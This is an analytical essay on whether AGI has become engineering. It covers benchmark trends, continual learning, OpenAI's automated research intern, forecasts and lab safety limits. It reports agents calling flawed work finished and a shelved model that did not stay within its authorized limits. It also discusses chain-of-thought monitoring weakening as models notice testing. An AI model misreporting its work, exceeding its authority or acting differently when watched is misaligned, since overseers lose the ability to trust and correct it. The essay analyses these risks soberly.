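Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 to 15 points a year, the index's rise implies about three doublings a year, or one every four months, which seems consistent with the time-horizon trend. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score automatically. If those tasks don't test long-term learning, both measures can keep rising without any improvement in it.

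Neither scale has a point marked "AGI", and a straight line on a graph doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. METR's trend is a straight line when plotted in doublings and a steep curve when plotted in hours, and neither graph shows how much more capable the models have become.

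A trend can also outlast the method that started it. The speed record for piston-engined aircraft rose from about 204 km/h in 1913 to 755 km/h in 1939, then hardly moved for thirty years, while jets kept getting faster. Someone who extended the trend in 1939 would have been right that aircraft would keep getting faster, but wrong to expect propeller aircraft to do so. Similarly, AI could keep improving through new methods, but the claim that AGI has become engineering requires the methods that companies already have to be enough.

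*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed much of the trend's recent speed to companies spending a rapidly growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% gets a fiftyfold increase that it can't repeat. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still described models' abilities in AI research as improving rapidly, though harder to measure.

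### Disagreement about what is missing

Not everyone who had worked with Altman shared his confidence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, said in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers. He thought models generalized far worse than people do, and he expected a system that could learn as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. Such a wide range suggests that he was estimating when someone would have a new idea.

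Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, goes further and calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the physical world works, largely from video, and use that knowledge to plan. Video is much harder to predict than text. A model can give a probability to every possible next token, but there are far too many possible next frames to do the same for video. LeCun would therefore have the system predict a simplified description of what will happen, for example that a car will stop at a red light, and ignore the exact pixels.

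The results of 2026 count against anyone who expected language models to stop improving. They help less in deciding between Altman and Sutskever, because companies got them both by making the same models bigger and by doing a good deal of research on new training methods. Altman can reply that he was right and that OpenAI reached AGI in September, as Greg Brockman believes, but that reply depends on a definition of AGI that doesn't require a system to do everything a typical adult can.

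Skeptics have suggested that several things are missing, including long-range planning, learning from few examples, and reliability. Developers have at least partial methods for these. The most serious gap is *continual learning*, or learning from experience after training ends. Skeptics aren't the only ones concerned about it, since Hassabis also listed it among the unsolved problems.

Continual learning is difficult because a neural network stores what it knows in numbers that many skills share. Training it on something new changes those numbers and can damage what it already knew, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught a model new facts and then tested it on older general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary retraining, by 71% with a popular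 lighter method, and by 11% when they updated only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a worked example, which usually improves a model's performance. The student doesn't get the example and learns from the teacher by making its own attempts. In their experiments, one model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones.

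These promising results make it less likely that continual learning needs an entirely new kind of machine. But learning a few prepared skills in sequence falls far short of learning from months in a job, where nobody marks which experiences are worth learning from and some are misleading. On NASA's scale, the work looks more like a laboratory demonstration than a prototype in realistic conditions.

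AGI may not need such a method. For many jobs, it could be enough for a company to give a model good notes and a very long input, then train a new version every few months on what users have taught it. A fair test would be to have a system do one job for three months, then compare it with a fresh copy given only the first system's notes. If the two performed equally well, and both had improved as much as a human newcomer does, the skeptics' main objection would be much weaker.

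### Several laboratories with one recipe

The strongest sign that the laboratories' work has become engineering is that they can reproduce one another's results. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives the company's comparison with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra scored 5.5 points higher at 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps. OpenAI acknowledged that Fable's result left out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Even by OpenAI's own figures, a rival's model was close to Astra in ability, though it cost far more.

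Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by about four months, or about five points at the index's usual pace. No single company's secret can therefore account for most of what these systems do.

The copies aren't fully independent, since researchers move between companies and some developers train their models partly on output from a rival's models. Nearly all these companies also use the same basic method, so they could all be missing the same thing that AGI requires. Their success shows that today's models are reproducible, which meets this sign of engineering, but nobody can reproduce an AGI until somebody has built one that others accept as AGI.

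### A research intern, delivered on time

In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, it said it had reached the first goal (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

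Meeting a date set almost a year earlier is evidence of good forecasting, and OpenAI deserves some credit for it, even from skeptics. But the company chose the definition and did the measuring, and "under human direction" could include a lot of help. A clearer test is how often its coding agents finish tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

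Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a model to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, an agent would complete all three unaided about 7% of the time. Researchers also told OpenAI that agents could report work as finished when it contained serious mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

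From these data, Naam calculates that agents inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous assignments and broken tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. Predicting OpenAI's figure from Epoch's index gives an answer 33 times too long. That gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months, and Naam finds that success on real work grew much more slowly than that rate between June and October. The true growth may be faster, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, and harder tasks would hold the success rate down.

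The goal for March 2028 is also less definite than it sounds. According to 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), a Chinese report, the plan OpenAI published in June said only that AI systems might be doing a considerable share of research alongside its staff by that date. A company could meet that description while people still supplied every important idea.

### Whether AI could find the missing idea

The intern also matters to the engineering claim because, if a company could build an automated researcher with known methods, that researcher might make the remaining discoveries. The date of AGI would still be uncertain, but its builders would no longer have to wait for a person to have the right idea.

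METR investigated this at Anthropic in November and estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year before AI can improve itself without people. But Anthropic made METR remove some of its most important evidence, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other resources could explain much of the acceleration.

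OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. Its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of Epoch's index, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, although the periods and methods differ. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the same Russian report, says OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some specialists in the first stage of training had developed ideas jointly with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

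In the September figures, OpenAI's agents averaged 3.1 working days for each day a researcher worked, and by October they averaged 5.7, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Like the number of facts in Cyc, this ratio measures effort.

The important question is whether agents are learning to choose good research directions. Agents did badly at this in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, but there has been some improvement. Newsroom America reports that on METR's task of designing new tests for AI, recent models such as Opus 5.5 reach a standard METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". An automated researcher that could reliably find the missing idea is a more realistic possibility than it was in 2025, but a company that relies on one still depends on a discovery.

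### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI takes over the programming at a leading laboratory in 2027. Naam writes that, on a scale like METR's, the scenario had AI doing software tasks several months long by now and more than a year long by the end of 2027. The project has since updated its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in spring 2026, and the median forecast for AGI was 2050.

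The two groups were predicting different things. The programming milestone concerns one kind of work at companies that are very good at using AI. The institute's experts were predicting a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, from translation to family law. Their median date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median would be later, at the date by which the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%.

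Both groups could be right if AI automated programming this decade but took another twenty years to master everything else. The AI Futures team expects the rest to follow quickly, because automated programmers would speed up all AI research. So the main disagreement is over how much automating programming would speed up the rest of that research. OpenAI's internal data are among the few public figures relevant to this question.

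Even after allowing for the different targets, the predicted dates are much too far apart for a project in its engineering phase. Two experienced builders may disagree by a year about when a bridge will open, but if they disagree by two decades, at least one of them must think the project lacks something that nobody knows how to make. None of the dates therefore deserves as much confidence as a construction schedule. AGI could still be near, since the institute's own experts have underestimated recent progress and the missing part could be found next year.

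### GPT-6.1 Astra and the problem of control

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved it because, in internal tests, it didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do. OpenAI deserves some credit for testing the model against a requirement and accepting a delay when the model failed. But the failure also shows that the company could build a highly capable model without being able to ensure that it met a basic specification.

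OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, so it evidently found a version it considered safe enough. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the model is OpenAI's first public one rated "High" for the ability to speed up AI development, and the company expanded monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. These measures can prevent a lot of harm, but they work by catching bad behavior, and a company can install them without knowing what caused that behavior.

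The Hanford reactor's physicists could work out from existing theory that something was absorbing neutrons and how much extra uranium would make up for it. AI developers have no comparable theory of why a model exceeds its authority. One of their main tools is *chain-of-thought monitoring*, which means reading the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to get worse as models become more aware that they are being tested. He wants companies to agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, though nobody has a proven one yet.

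On November 30, Altman and Brockman supported such limits, which they want laboratories to raise as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. The next day, Altman told an Amazon conference that he expected progress to speed up again in 2027 (Business Standard, 2026). Both statements may be sincere, but if the companies adopt the limits, they will be able to give firm dates only for models below the first limit, because going past it will depend on monitoring research that nobody knows how to schedule.
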